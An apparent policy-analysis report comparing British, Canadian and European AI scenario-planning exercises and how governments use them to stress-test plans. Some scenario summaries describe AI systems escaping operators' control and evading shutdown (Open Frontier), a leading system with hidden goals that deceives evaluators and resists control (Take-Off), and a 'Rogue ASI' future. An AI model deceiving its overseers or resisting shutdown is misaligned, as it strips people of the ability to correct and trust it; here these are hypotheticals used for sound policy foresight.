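The team made small changes to the 2023 uncertainties after peer review. It separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use AI, which gave it six uncertainties instead of five. The old scale could not represent a country that uses AI everywhere and still keeps most people in work. The team also moved shortages of data and computing power into the "capability" uncertainty and renamed "safety" to "security".

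Each uncertainty has a scale from 1 to 5:

| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | Progress accelerates, and AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks |
| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries control the most advanced AI | Many compete, and open models rival closed ones |
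| Security | AI often evades control, and accidents and misuse are severe | AI acts as intended, and accidents and misuse are rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mostly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI is part of the whole economy and acts with a lot of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly assists workers and creates many new jobs | AI mainly replaces workers and creates few new jobs |
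| Global cooperation | Rivalry causes conflict and disrupts supply chains | Countries still compete but agree on shared standards |

A high score can be good or bad. A 5 for security is welcome, while a 5 for labour displacement means mass redundancies. These are the scores for the five scenarios:

| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
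| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

GO-Science gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the scenario itself but a 2 in an annex.

### Five futures, three levels of technology

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have almost the same technology, and in both, progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, a fall in AI share prices that year slows economic growth without causing a recession. Companies worry about legal liability and public opposition, so they limit what AI may do on its own, and the economy gains little.

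In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. The economy grows more than in Slow Burn, but attackers can automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Some AI systems escape their operators' control and evade attempts to shut them down.

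Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have the same level of technology, with AI that can do most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, legal rules, social preferences and shortages of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Unemployment is stable and real wages rise. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and an AI worker is much cheaper than a human one. Firms automate suddenly from 2029, and only half of the people they replace find new jobs. A fall in consumer spending cancels out almost all the growth that AI should have brought.

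Take-Off is the only scenario in which automating AI R&D leads to rapid self-improvement. AI outperforms experts at virtually every cognitive task, and a partnership between the American government and leading companies controls access to the best systems. Economic growth matches that of the post-war boom, yet unemployment exceeds recession levels. The leading system has hidden goals, resists human control and already runs critical infrastructure.

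The pairs are useful for policy because each holds the technology roughly constant. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, for example, have much the same AI, but it produces rising wages in one and mass unemployment in the other. The difference comes from market concentration, the supply of computing power, law and international cooperation, some of which a government can influence.

### Choosing five from 15,625

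Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Limiting capability to the three values the team used reduces this to 9,375. Using only the two extremes of each scale, as in the 2023 exercise that narrowed 32 combinations to five, would give 64.

GO-Science says it used the same method as before, but the four steps it describes are those of the 2023 exercise. For the new set, it does not report how many combinations the team considered, which ones it rejected or whether experts voted. It says only that the team combined the uncertainties in different ways, using research and expert judgement. It also matches four of the new scenarios to ones from 2023, so the team probably revised the old set instead of starting again.

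Revising scenarios that departments already knew is sensible, but it makes the new scenarios depend on choices from 2023 that outsiders could not fully check either.

The published material allows some checking, because GO-Science describes which outcomes tend to go together. For example, it argues that no country can guarantee security alone, since secure AI requires internationally agreed standards. Yet the Transformation Economy scenario scores 4 for security and 1 for cooperation. In its narrative, technical research makes most systems behave as intended, while enforcing good practice worldwide remains difficult, which partly reconciles the two scores. This could be a reasonable exception, but without a record of the discussion, a department cannot tell whether the experts accepted it or nobody noticed the conflict.

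### What changed from the 2023 set

The first set's scores are in its web edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025). Comparing them with the new ones shows ten changes in the four scenarios that have a predecessor. GO-Science explains six of them:

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Changes with an explanation | Changes without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | Access up from 1, adoption from 2 to 1 | None |
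| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | Capability from 3 to 1 | None |
| Augmented Growth | None | New scenario | |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Adoption from 3 to 5 | Capability from 4 to 3, security from 5 to 4 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Security from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 | Access from 1 to 2, adoption from 5 to 4 |

Evaluators in the old scenario could not tell whether the system was safe, whereas readers of Take-Off learn that the system is deceiving everyone. Officials living through that future would not know this. They would see failures that looked like isolated incidents and fixes that seemed to work, so they might well believe that they were in a world with a security score of 4. A workshop on Take-Off would therefore be more realistic if the organisers did not reveal the deception to participants until the end.

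GO-Science kept the number of scenarios at five, so it had to remove one to add Augmented Growth. It merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped. Unpredictable Advanced AI had combined very capable AI with open access and low use, and no 2026 scenario has a similar combination. Every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 for adoption and no more than 3 for access.

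Departments therefore cannot use the scenarios to test a plan against a future in which AI is very capable but most organisations do not use it. GO-Science acknowledges that laws, culture or restricted access could hold back adoption in this way, and that fewer people would then lose their jobs.

The scenarios also omit a future in which anyone can download very capable AI. GO-Science estimates that open-weight models currently lag closed ones by about three months. In Take-Off, the main developers have stopped releasing open-weight models, partly to prevent misuse. A biosecurity planner might want to know what happens if developers keep releasing them, but the only scenario in which open models rival closed ones, Open Frontier, has the lowest level of AI capability.

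### The slowest scenario has moved up

A capability score of 1 used to describe disappointing AI, but GO-Science now sets even this level well above the systems of 2026. In the Slow Burn scenario, AI outperforms experts in cybersecurity and matches a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks. It still needs people to step in occasionally, has few original ideas and struggles to retain new skills.

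This makes scores from the two sets hard to compare. Open Frontier scores two points lower on capability than its predecessor, the AI "Wild West", but its AI systems may well be more powerful. A department that tested a plan against "capability 1" in the old set would have to test it again.

The new minimum may also become outdated quickly. At this level, AI can complete tasks in software and similar fields that would take an experienced person days, but GO-Science already cites early signs in 2026 of AI managing coding tasks that take weeks. The limits Slow Burn sets on AI's judgement and open-ended work could hold for longer than its limits on coding.

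The set also has no scenario in which progress stops in 2026 or 2027. In both slow scenarios, it continues for about two years first. A department that had budgeted for large savings from better AI by 2028 might want to test its plans against an earlier stall. Slow Burn can partly serve as that test, because in that scenario organisations use AI so cautiously that it brings little growth. Events since publication have not made an earlier stall look more likely. In late November, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to tell MPs that the most advanced models were improving "much faster than anyone expected", according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

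### A favourable scenario with some policy in it

The 2023 set had no favourable scenario, so GO-Science added Augmented Growth to give "a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities". Officials can now test a strict rule against a scenario in which AI would have gone fairly well without it.

The scenario includes an economic boom, better health care and secure AI. GO-Science thinks the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9 per cent a year. But many workers lose skills and cannot cope when their AI systems fail, and some lower-skilled jobs become harder and less rewarding. Governments also suspect one another of evading the safety standards.

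GO-Science once objected that a favourable scenario would have to include government action, and that objection still partly holds. All five scenarios are supposed to be policy-off, but in Augmented Growth the members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, have established shared safety standards with other allies. Britain could hardly have joined without a decision by its government. The scenario also has much better public services, and the state runs most health care in Britain. GO-Science may regard such steps as a continuation of existing policy, but it does not say where existing policy ends.

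In the scenario, Britain has apparently already signed an international agreement on AI safety, so it is poorly suited to a department that wants to test whether Britain should sign one. It is better suited to backcasting, in which officials start from the agreement and work out what the government would have to do to get it.

### The health department's version

The Department of Health and Social Care provides the only detailed example of a department using the revised scenarios. Its account appears in the same publication, so its officials must have worked from drafts.

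The department kept the structure of six uncertainties but treated high capability as a given. It reasoned that advanced AI would exist in any case, and that the real question was how the health system would deploy and govern it and benefit from it. It then reinterpreted four of the other uncertainties:

- Access became a question of whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI on a large scale, and whom it would depend on.
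- Security became a question of whether rules can manage risk without making Britain less competitive.
- Adoption became a question of how deeply the system uses AI, and whether this builds British capability or ties it to one supplier.
- Global cooperation became a question of whether Britain builds AI or buys it, and how much influence it has over international standards.

Labour displacement is not on this list, though the department did examine effects on the workforce later.

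Officials chose the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and extended each further into the future. They compared their effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics, people from the AI sector and officials, and used the transcripts to refine the scenarios. The account lists no patient groups among the interviewees and reports no resulting policy changes.

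GO-Science wanted much of this adaptation. It kept the published scenarios deliberately broad and encourages departments to work out what each would mean for their own field. If the transport department also adapted the scenarios, its officials could still discuss Transformation Economy with colleagues from health and have roughly the same world in mind.

The department left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier because they lack advanced AI, but they are also the two scenarios in which AI is hardest to introduce into hospitals. In Slow Burn, public opposition discourages its use in health care, and in Open Frontier cultural expectations do. The department named adoption as an uncertainty, yet the three scenarios it kept hardly vary in adoption, with scores of 4, 5 and 4.

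This could affect staffing decisions. Suppose the department plans to train fewer radiologists because AI will read most scans. The plan could look sound in all three scenarios the department uses but fail in Slow Burn, where the public objects and doctors still have to read the scans. The Treasury, which uses all five scenarios, might assume that AI saves the health service very little, and the two budgets would conflict.

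Departments can add detail to the scenarios and still share a baseline, but not if each department chooses which scenarios to consider. GO-Science could ask departments to record at least a brief result for all five scenarios before concentrating on the ones they find most relevant.

### An illustration: retraining grants in five futures

In the illustrative stress test below, the policy, figures and verdicts are invented. Only the descriptions of each future come from GO-Science.

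In a hypothetical scheme, the government offers £5,000 from 2027 to any office worker who has lost a job to AI. The money pays for a course of up to a year that leads to an occupation on an official list. The budget is £500 million a year, enough for 100,000 people.

In **Slow Burn**, few people qualify, so part of the budget goes unspent. Job losses are limited to the most junior and routine roles, and many firms hire fewer people rather than lay off staff. A graduate who never gets a first job in accountancy has not lost one, so she receives nothing. The policy needs to be modified, starting with who is eligible.

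In **Open Frontier**, technology, finance and professional firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most find other work, often at much lower pay. If the government judges a grant scheme by how many recipients find a job, the scheme will look like a success even if they would have found one anyway. The government should instead compare recipients' earnings with those of similar people who did not get a grant. It should also be wary of training thousands of people to audit AI systems, because only a limited number of well-paid new jobs appear.

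Under **Augmented Growth**, the scheme works but may be partly redundant. There are many new jobs in the AI industry and in supervising AI elsewhere, and growing companies have their own reasons to pay for training. People who still have jobs may need more help, since many are losing skills or depend entirely on AI to do their work, but the scheme's rules exclude them.

**Transformation Economy.** Suppose a million people lose their jobs in a year. The retraining budget would cover one in ten of them. According to GO-Science, only half of displaced workers find new work, which would leave 500,000 unemployed. If weak consumer spending limits the number of vacancies, a newly trained applicant takes a job that another unemployed person would have filled, and the total stays at 500,000. Retraining reduces that total only where employers cannot fill posts for lack of skills. GO-Science expects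 displaced workers to move eventually into care, hospitality and construction, at significantly lower wages. Tax revenue is also falling and welfare spending rising in this scenario, so the Treasury would be looking for cuts just as demand for retraining grants peaked.

In **Take-Off**, a course in almost any kind of office work could be out of date before the student finishes it. New jobs that depend on physical presence or human contact appear, but robots can already do complex work in many industries. The economy is growing fast, so there is more income to share than in Transformation Economy if the government can tax the owners of capital. Direct income support would probably do more good than training, but neither would address the danger from the AI system itself.

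An official might respond by redesigning the scheme to drop the requirement to have lost a job, favour courses for work done in person, and have a budget that rises automatically with unemployment. That version does better in the first four scenarios but would still be far from sufficient in Transformation Economy.

The scenarios also help planners choose signposts. GO-Science notes that hiring has slowed more for entry-level jobs and jobs exposed to AI, though there is limited good evidence that AI is the cause. Junior hiring would be a poor signpost for telling the scenarios apart, because it falls in Slow Burn, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The share of displaced workers who find another job would be more informative. Most find one in Open Frontier, but only half do in Transformation Economy and Take-Off.

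The baseline does not say how many people lose their jobs. GO-Science sets out its economic assumptions mostly in words, such as "recession-era" unemployment, or by comparison with the past. In Slow Burn AI spreads as electricity did, in Open Frontier as the internet did, and in Augmented Growth as smartphones did. The education department could run the same test with 200,000 job losses and the Treasury with two million, and both would be consistent with the text. GO-Science says that further modelling is under way in the Future of Work Unit and a planned AI Economics Institute. Until departments also work from the same figures, their estimates of the cost of Transformation Economy could differ tenfold.

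### Evidence that other departments use it

GO-Science claims that departments used the first set of scenarios widely, but it gives no figures and describes only one user, the health department. Independent confirmation is hard to find. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), an article for civil servants, covers the aims of the new set and the exercises that GO-Science recommends, but mentions no department that had carried one out. The article appeared only three weeks after the new scenarios.

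Departments have little reason to publish their stress tests, and a frank one could embarrass a minister, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that nobody uses the 2026 scenarios. The Ministry of Justice, which took part in the AI workshops, also worked with government actuaries on scenarios for how climate change could affect its buildings, services and finances. The Government Actuary's Department's *Climate scenario analysis* links that work to an established framework for reporting climate risks, and departments that have to report on a risk need to analyse it. No equivalent framework obliges them to report how their plans would fare in the AI scenarios Slow Burn or Take-Off.

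The AI scenarios have little formal authority. Every page of the GO-Science PDF carries a notice that the document is not a statement of government policy. McLean offers departments her team's help but does not require them to use the scenarios. GO-Science suggests that each team choose its own indicators of which future is approaching, so departments could end up tracking different indicators as well as planning for different futures. It names nobody to check whether departments use the scenarios.

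Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, a month after the scenarios were published. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Shared scenarios could help ministers debate these questions but cannot settle them, because a minister worried about jobs can cite Transformation Economy and one worried about losing control of AI can cite Take-Off.

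On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter from AISI, which had helped to write the scenarios. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. It also thought that self-improvement without human involvement had come much closer in recent months. Five months earlier, the Take-Off scenario had described such a world as one of five futures, with no probabilities attached. The letter gave the prime minister AISI's judgement about where the world was heading.

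## Canada: a closed security workshop, a foresight unit and a public consultation

Canada's government has tried most parts of national scenario planning for AI but has not connected them. In March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI scenarios and national security. In October the government asked the public what a new AI strategy should include. Its foresight unit published four AI scenarios in February 2026, and the strategy followed in June. Neither set of scenarios had the status of Britain's shared baseline, so departments did not have to use either.

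### A day in Ottawa

About 30 people met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The Privy Council Office partnered with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, which published an account of the day in 2026. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, says the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule lets an intelligence official speculate freely about an ally, but it also prevents readers from knowing whether a warning about AI companies came from an official, a researcher or a competitor.

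Participants received the scenarios in a background paper before they arrived. They could question the scenarios and add detail, but unlike the Mont Fleur team, they did not write them. Staff from the government's foresight unit led two of the small groups. Participants could comment on a draft of the report, though the final version does not necessarily reflect everyone's views.

### Five futures from thirty

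The scenarios combine three variables. Capability gain is how fast AI improves, and it has five possible trajectories to 2030:

- **Stall:** AI is barely more capable than today.
- **Plateau:** AI improves a good deal, then slows down in some key areas.
- **Fast:** AI keeps improving quickly and is on course to surpass people at everything in later years or decades.
- **Accelerating:** AI reaches AGI, possibly because it has automated much of AI R&D.
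- **Exponential:** many copies of AGI work in parallel and produce superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks.

Controllability is how far users can rely on AI to do what they intend, and the authors consider only two levels, high and low. The third variable is the number of developers at the frontier, which can be many, two or one. A company that automated AI R&D first might pull far ahead of its rivals, but stolen or freely published models would help them catch up.

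These variables give 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), from which the authors chose five scenarios:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Human control | Leading developers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Much improved | Many | Misuse by criminals, terrorists and hostile states |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly good | Many | Accidents, misuse and a gradual loss of human influence |
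| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Good | Two or more | War between the owners |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Good | One | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | None | One or more | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme futures because they thought governments neglected them. They treated Plateau and Fast as much the same, since nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last. They skipped the Accelerating trajectory because they expected AGI to be a brief stage. Once one system matches a human expert, its owner can run many copies at high speed, which they thought would soon lead to superintelligence.

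The CIGI scenarios skip AGI, going straight from AI that still has important gaps to AI that people can no longer understand. They therefore leave out a scenario that an employment ministry would badly need, in which AI can do nearly any office job but then improves slowly for years, for example because electricity is short. Britain's Transformation Economy scenario comes close to this.

The paper also includes scenarios that it considers very unlikely. It calls five years of minimal progress "highly unrealistic" and has the same opinion of reliable human control over a superintelligence by 2030. It keeps AI Stall as a lower limit on progress, and Hypercompetition and Hyperpower because some companies and policymakers are hoping for such control. A reader who shares these doubts has only Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI left, and will probably conclude that AI development should stop short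 of AGI. The paper does recommend preventing AGI and superintelligence everywhere until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. That recommendation may be right, but the choice of scenarios makes other conclusions hard to reach.

They describe their most hopeful future only in footnotes. In it, a worldwide ban agreed by governments keeps AI below AGI, and the world becomes prosperous without being one breakthrough away from disaster. They think such a ban would be hard to maintain. If this future had been a full scenario, officials could have used it for backcasting.

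### What the participants disputed

Participants disagreed with the background paper, and with one another, on several points that affect what Canada should do.

One question was how much of the danger depends on further progress in AI. The group that discussed the AI Stall scenario kept returning to the adoption of existing systems. One participant thought adoption alone "will entirely change the national security landscape", partly because security services might be slow to notice new threats or use new tools. If so, a government that plans mainly for superintelligence could miss much of the trouble that existing systems will cause.

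Another question was whether anyone could resist a superintelligence. According to the scenarios, whoever controls one has "effective omnipotence" over everyone who does not. In the closing session, several participants wanted to look for its weaknesses instead of assuming that it would win at everything. The group discussing an American superintelligence thought that energy, costs and supply chains would limit it. The disagreement matters for Canada because it is unlikely to build such a system itself. If a superintelligence would be omnipotent, Canada can only try to prevent it, but if it would depend on power stations and chip factories, Canada would have time to respond.

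Some members of the same group thought that "all problems might disappear" if a superintelligence supplied the solutions. Others replied that many global problems persist because governments lack the will, rather than the ideas, to solve them.

Participants also did not agree on how widely control of AI should be spread. One said the riskiest scenarios were those with superintelligence in the fewest hands, and the summary of the discussion favours distributed control. But in Precarious Precipice, the spread of advanced systems helps terrorists and rogue states, and in Hypercompetition, the existence of rivals creates the risk of war. The authors suggest putting the most powerful AI under an international body that includes competing military powers, so that each could retaliate if another tried to seize it.

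Participants considered an American and a Chinese version of Hyperpower. They saw possible benefits in the American version, but also serious risks, including a pre-emptive nuclear strike by a rival and a military coup. They identified no benefits in the Chinese version, and some called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen". The technology was the same in both, so the difference came from what participants believed about the two governments.

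Several of them saw the United States as an ally that shared Canada's values. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested hoping "to be on their good side when they develop ASI". Canada's relationship with the United States is an obvious critical uncertainty, but none of the five scenarios was designed to vary it.

Participants doubted whether planning for the Rogue ASI scenario would help, since people might be unable to imagine the threat. They discussed using electromagnetic pulses to destroy the world's electronics, and acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation. One participant argued for preparing because stockpiles and offline archives would be useful in many other disasters, just as laws that require wheelchair ramps also help people with prams.

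### Preparing for AGI within five years

The main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including one in which somebody develops AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5 per cent chance of this would make it irresponsible to have no plan, because the consequences would be so large. They do not claim that it is likely. The 5 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate, so it does not indicate how much a government should spend.

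They divide policies into "no regrets" actions, similar to Britain's low-regret areas, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one scenario. Governments would normally carry out the first kind and only prepare the second, but they think governments may need to implement both as soon as possible. They describe the cost as relatively modest but give no figures.

Some of the bets also conflict. For AI Stall, the authors recommend removing rules that hold back adoption. For Precarious Precipice, they recommend international limits, if needed, on how far societies automate. A government that removed those rules could find it much harder to adopt such limits later, so it would want to know which of these worlds it was entering. Participants saw this problem and asked for objective measures of progress and for responses agreed in advance for when AI crossed certain thresholds.

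The scenarios may also have become outdated since the workshop. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 can complete coding and engineering tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. METR's time horizon for software tasks had already reached 12 hours by February 2026, though the comparison is rough because the scenario does not specify a success rate.

### The foresight unit's four scenarios

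The government's foresight unit imagined a very different future. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* contains four scenarios, illustrated with comics, short stories and invented documents, some of them dated 2035:

- In **AI everywhere all at once**, sensors and AI systems in homes, schools and streets constantly make decisions about people, and many have accepted the end of privacy.
- In **Wired for connection**, people let AI agents manage their friendships and romances, and some prefer the agents to human company.
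- In **Algorithms in the shadows**, institutions have rushed to use cheap, unreliable AI, and people harmed by its mistakes struggle to find anyone responsible.
- In **Automation's ripples and riptides**, AI changes most jobs without fully automating them. Employers adopt it, abandon it and adopt it again.

The illustrations show how these futures would affect particular people. A school's online dashboard shows a mother that her 11-year-old son fidgets 32.7 per cent more than his classmates. A woman with good credit applies for 22 flats, and an automated system used by landlords rejects her every time. The system has recorded her brother, who looks after her son while she works nights, as a suspicious visitor. An insurer refunds a customer $8,634.74 because its faulty AI had set his premiums too high.

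Officials who work on privacy or housing can recognise future complaints in these stories more easily than in a scenario about a war between superintelligences.

Policy Horizons drew on a literature review, discussions with government analysts and decision makers, and long conversations with AI experts. It does not mention involving the public, and it does not set out critical uncertainties or combinations of outcomes. Its four scenarios are closer to views of one future than to alternatives, since the fidgeting boy, the rejected tenant and the overcharged driver could all live in the same city in 2035. This limits the scenarios' use in stress-testing, because a policy that depends on AI spreading slowly would fail in all four.

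### Two sets with opposite assumptions

The sets of scenarios differ most obviously in how capable AI becomes. Three of CIGI's five scenarios contain superintelligence by 2030. None of the Policy Horizons scenarios contains AGI, and AI in them still makes elementary mistakes in 2035. In one comic, a phone overhears its owner complain about a friend and blocks the friend to protect the owner's mental health.

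They also differ on whether AI has to be reliable before people will use it widely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota generally assume that it does, so reliability improves greatly in both of their scenarios without superintelligence, though they accept that competition could push some organisations into using systems they know are unreliable. Policy Horizons focuses on the adoption of unreliable systems, which organisations choose because they are cheap and keep because they have already paid for them. Ordinary experience of computer systems in large organisations gives this some support, since the people who suffer from a bad purchase are rarely the ones who made it.

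These assumptions lead to different policies. If reliability leads to adoption, a government can encourage companies to use AI and expect them to prefer systems that work. If adoption comes before reliability, the government also needs inspectors, a right of appeal and a way for the tenant to find out why landlords keep rejecting her.

The proposed remedies also differ. Cass-Beggs and da Mota concentrate on agreements between governments, especially the United States and China. Policy Horizons draws attention to problems that Canadian regulators and courts could handle, such as discrimination, data breaches and compensation. Canada needs to think about both. But Policy Horizons does not mention the workshop, although its staff had helped to run it, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not include Policy Horizons' work in their examples of AI scenario studies. A department that wanted to use both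 bodies of work would have to reconcile them itself.

### Eleven thousand responses

The government consulted the public separately. According to *Canada's National AI Strategy* by the Cultural Policy Hub, which took part, the government launched a national AI "sprint" in October 2025 that included a 30-day public consultation with more than 11,300 respondents. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) refers to more than 11,000 submissions and to advice from a task force of 28 experts.

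The consultation drew far more people than the 32 in Britain's workshops or the 300 in Finland's dialogues, but it was not a public dialogue, because people chose whether to respond and did not have to discuss the subject first. An open call is useful for collecting ideas and objections, especially from organised groups, but it does not reliably show what a typical Canadian would think after a weekend discussing the subject.

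Respondents could not have read the published version of either set of scenarios, because both came out in 2026. The strategy does not mention showing them any other scenarios or explain how officials analysed the submissions. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, writes in his introduction that the strategy reflects people's voices, concerns and ambitions. That may be true, but nobody can check it without knowing which proposals the responses changed.

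The government could have made better use of its foresight unit here. A comic about a rejected tenant is easier to respond to than a question about algorithmic accountability. If the government had published the Policy Horizons scenarios in October, it could have asked people whether the landlord's system should be legal and who should compensate the tenant. It could also have asked Policy Horizons to illustrate daily life in Precarious Precipice, so that the public could discuss rapid AI progress as well as unreliable AI.

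### Is the strategy silent on security?

The strategy appeared on 4 June 2026. Da Mota and three other experts later discussed it in a Canadian security forum. The forum's editors described the strategy as "silent when it comes to security or military considerations".

The Canadian government promises to work with frontier AI companies and international partners to protect Canadians from cyber and national security threats. It plans to work with the police and intelligence agencies to test and deploy Canadian technology for cyber defence and threat detection. It also wants investment in its priority sectors to favour products with both civilian and military uses. It has set aside $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute to track emerging risks and evaluate models.

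Security is nevertheless a small part of the plan. The safety institute gets $50 million, the same as a programme to help artists and other creators use AI, while a new fund for technology companies gets $500 million. The government is more concerned about who owns the infrastructure. *Canada launches 'AI for All Strategy' to boost sovereignty, create jobs* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Mark Carney, called dependence on foreign technology a serious risk to national security. He was more cautious about this dependence than the workshop participants who had hoped to stay on good terms with the United States.

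The strategy doesn't discuss AGI, superintelligence or loss of control, and it mentions neither the workshop nor any scenarios. It reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but treats this as part of a problem of low trust and poor AI literacy. A free course at a public library can teach people to check a chatbot's answers, but it won't reassure someone who fears that nobody will be able to control a much more powerful system. Participants in the government's own workshop had taken that fear seriously.

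Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security made the strongest criticism in the forum. He cited the Ottawa workshop and argued that the strategy should have treated four risks as Canadian security interests, each with a mandate and a budget: loss of control, extreme concentration of power, war between great powers and catastrophic misuse. He answered the objection that Canada will not build AGI by saying that this gives the country more reason to influence the rules while it still can.

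The other contributors had different priorities. Jennifer Irish and Dave McMahon, who have both worked in government, called the strategy a good foundation and asked for more work on disinformation and cyber defence. Da Mota had helped write the workshop report, but he did not mention superintelligence in his answer. He worried that AI would erode trust in information and weaken human judgement, and thought the government had confused owning technology with controlling it.

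### Looking for the workshop's influence

Several policies in the strategy match the workshop's "no regrets" list, including skills training, access to computing power, safety research and support for AI adoption. This is weak evidence that the workshop influenced the strategy, because a government worried about productivity would have wanted most of these policies anyway. The strategy contains no emergency plan for a sudden jump in AI capability and no preparations for an international agreement on superintelligence, either of which would have been much better evidence.

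The workshop's main finding is absent from the June strategy, the government's most prominent public statement on AI, but the workshop may still have had an effect elsewhere. The department responsible for innovation and industry led the work on the strategy, while the workshop's government host was the Privy Council Office. Security officials may have used the scenarios in plans they cannot publish, and Devlen hoped that a forthcoming national security strategy would cover the risks he had listed.

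The scenarios could have improved the strategy even on its own subject, which is adoption. The government wants the share of businesses that use AI to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034. An official could have tested that target against both sets:

- In **AI Stall**, the target makes good sense, because most of the economic gains come from wider use of existing technology.
- In **Precarious Precipice**, competition might push adoption past 60 per cent without government help. Officials would be more worried about unreliable AI in critical infrastructure and about massive job losses. The strategy aims for up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031 but does not estimate how many will disappear.
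- In **Algorithms in the shadows**, the government could reach its target and make the country worse off, because the target counts businesses that use AI whether or not it works.
- In **Automation's ripples and riptides**, some of the businesses that wait are right to do so. The strategy reports that 78 per cent of firms without AI do not see how it would improve what they sell, and calls this a "translation problem".

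In the three scenarios with superintelligence by 2030, a target for 2034 is irrelevant. Ministers would probably not have abandoned the target after a test like this, but they might have decided to measure whether AI was helping the businesses that adopted it, and to publish an estimate of job losses beside the estimate of new jobs.

The Government of Canada accepts that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate and promises to review and update the plan, but it gives no date for a review and names no event that would trigger one. The participants in Ottawa had asked for such triggers 14 months earlier. The expanded AI Safety Institute would be an obvious body to monitor them.

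## Exercises run outside government: European scenarios and RAND's crisis games

Research institutes also write scenarios and run exercises on their own initiative. In July 2025 CFG published five scenarios about advanced AI, mainly for European policymakers. Five months later, some of its researchers and colleagues from RAND's European arm urged the president of the European Commission to order a report on preparing for AGI. RAND has also run two-hour games for officials, analysts and students in which an AI crisis has already begun.

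### Five scenarios with two endings each

The scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each has two endings:

- **Plateau:** AI runs short of good training data and settles into useful but narrow products.
- **Big AI:** capable agents become part of daily life, and a few companies control them.
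- **Diplomacy:** a major AI incident slows development. The slowdown either leads to steady, controlled progress or gives way to renewed competition.
- **Arms race:** state-backed American and Chinese projects compete, which ends in war or in a long stand-off.
- **Take-off:** AI speeds up its own development until it reaches superintelligence.

In Plateau, for example, the leading company, the fictional FrontierAI, starts a last huge training run early in 2027 with five times the computing power of any public model. In the ending "A bright winter", the result disappoints and investors pull out, but people have time to adapt to cheap and fairly modest AI. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. A rival soon releases a similar model that anyone can download, and by December a research group has removed its safeguards. Automated attacks then overwhelm small companies and local governments.

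An official could use these two scenarios to test a plan to run public services on freely available models. The plan looks cheap and sensible in "A bright winter". In "Decentralised mayhem", the United States, the EU and China ban open publication of the largest models, so the official would want to know how the services could continue without new models.

The scenarios, however, already include policy responses. In Decentralised mayhem, the EU turns its cybersecurity agency into a police force with emergency powers. A Commission official who wanted to test that idea would find it already built into the scenario.

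### Choosing what the future depends on

CFG began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. It reduced them to nine by looking for those in the middle of the chain of cause and effect. It dropped public backlash and a global economic crisis because they shape the future mainly through other parameters, such as a treaty or the money available for AI. It also dropped job losses, because they depend largely on what AI can do without people.

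In 2026, GO-Science reached the opposite conclusion about jobs and made labour displacement a separate uncertainty. An employment ministry would therefore find GO-Science's scenarios more useful, while CFG's scenarios suit officials who work on AI development.

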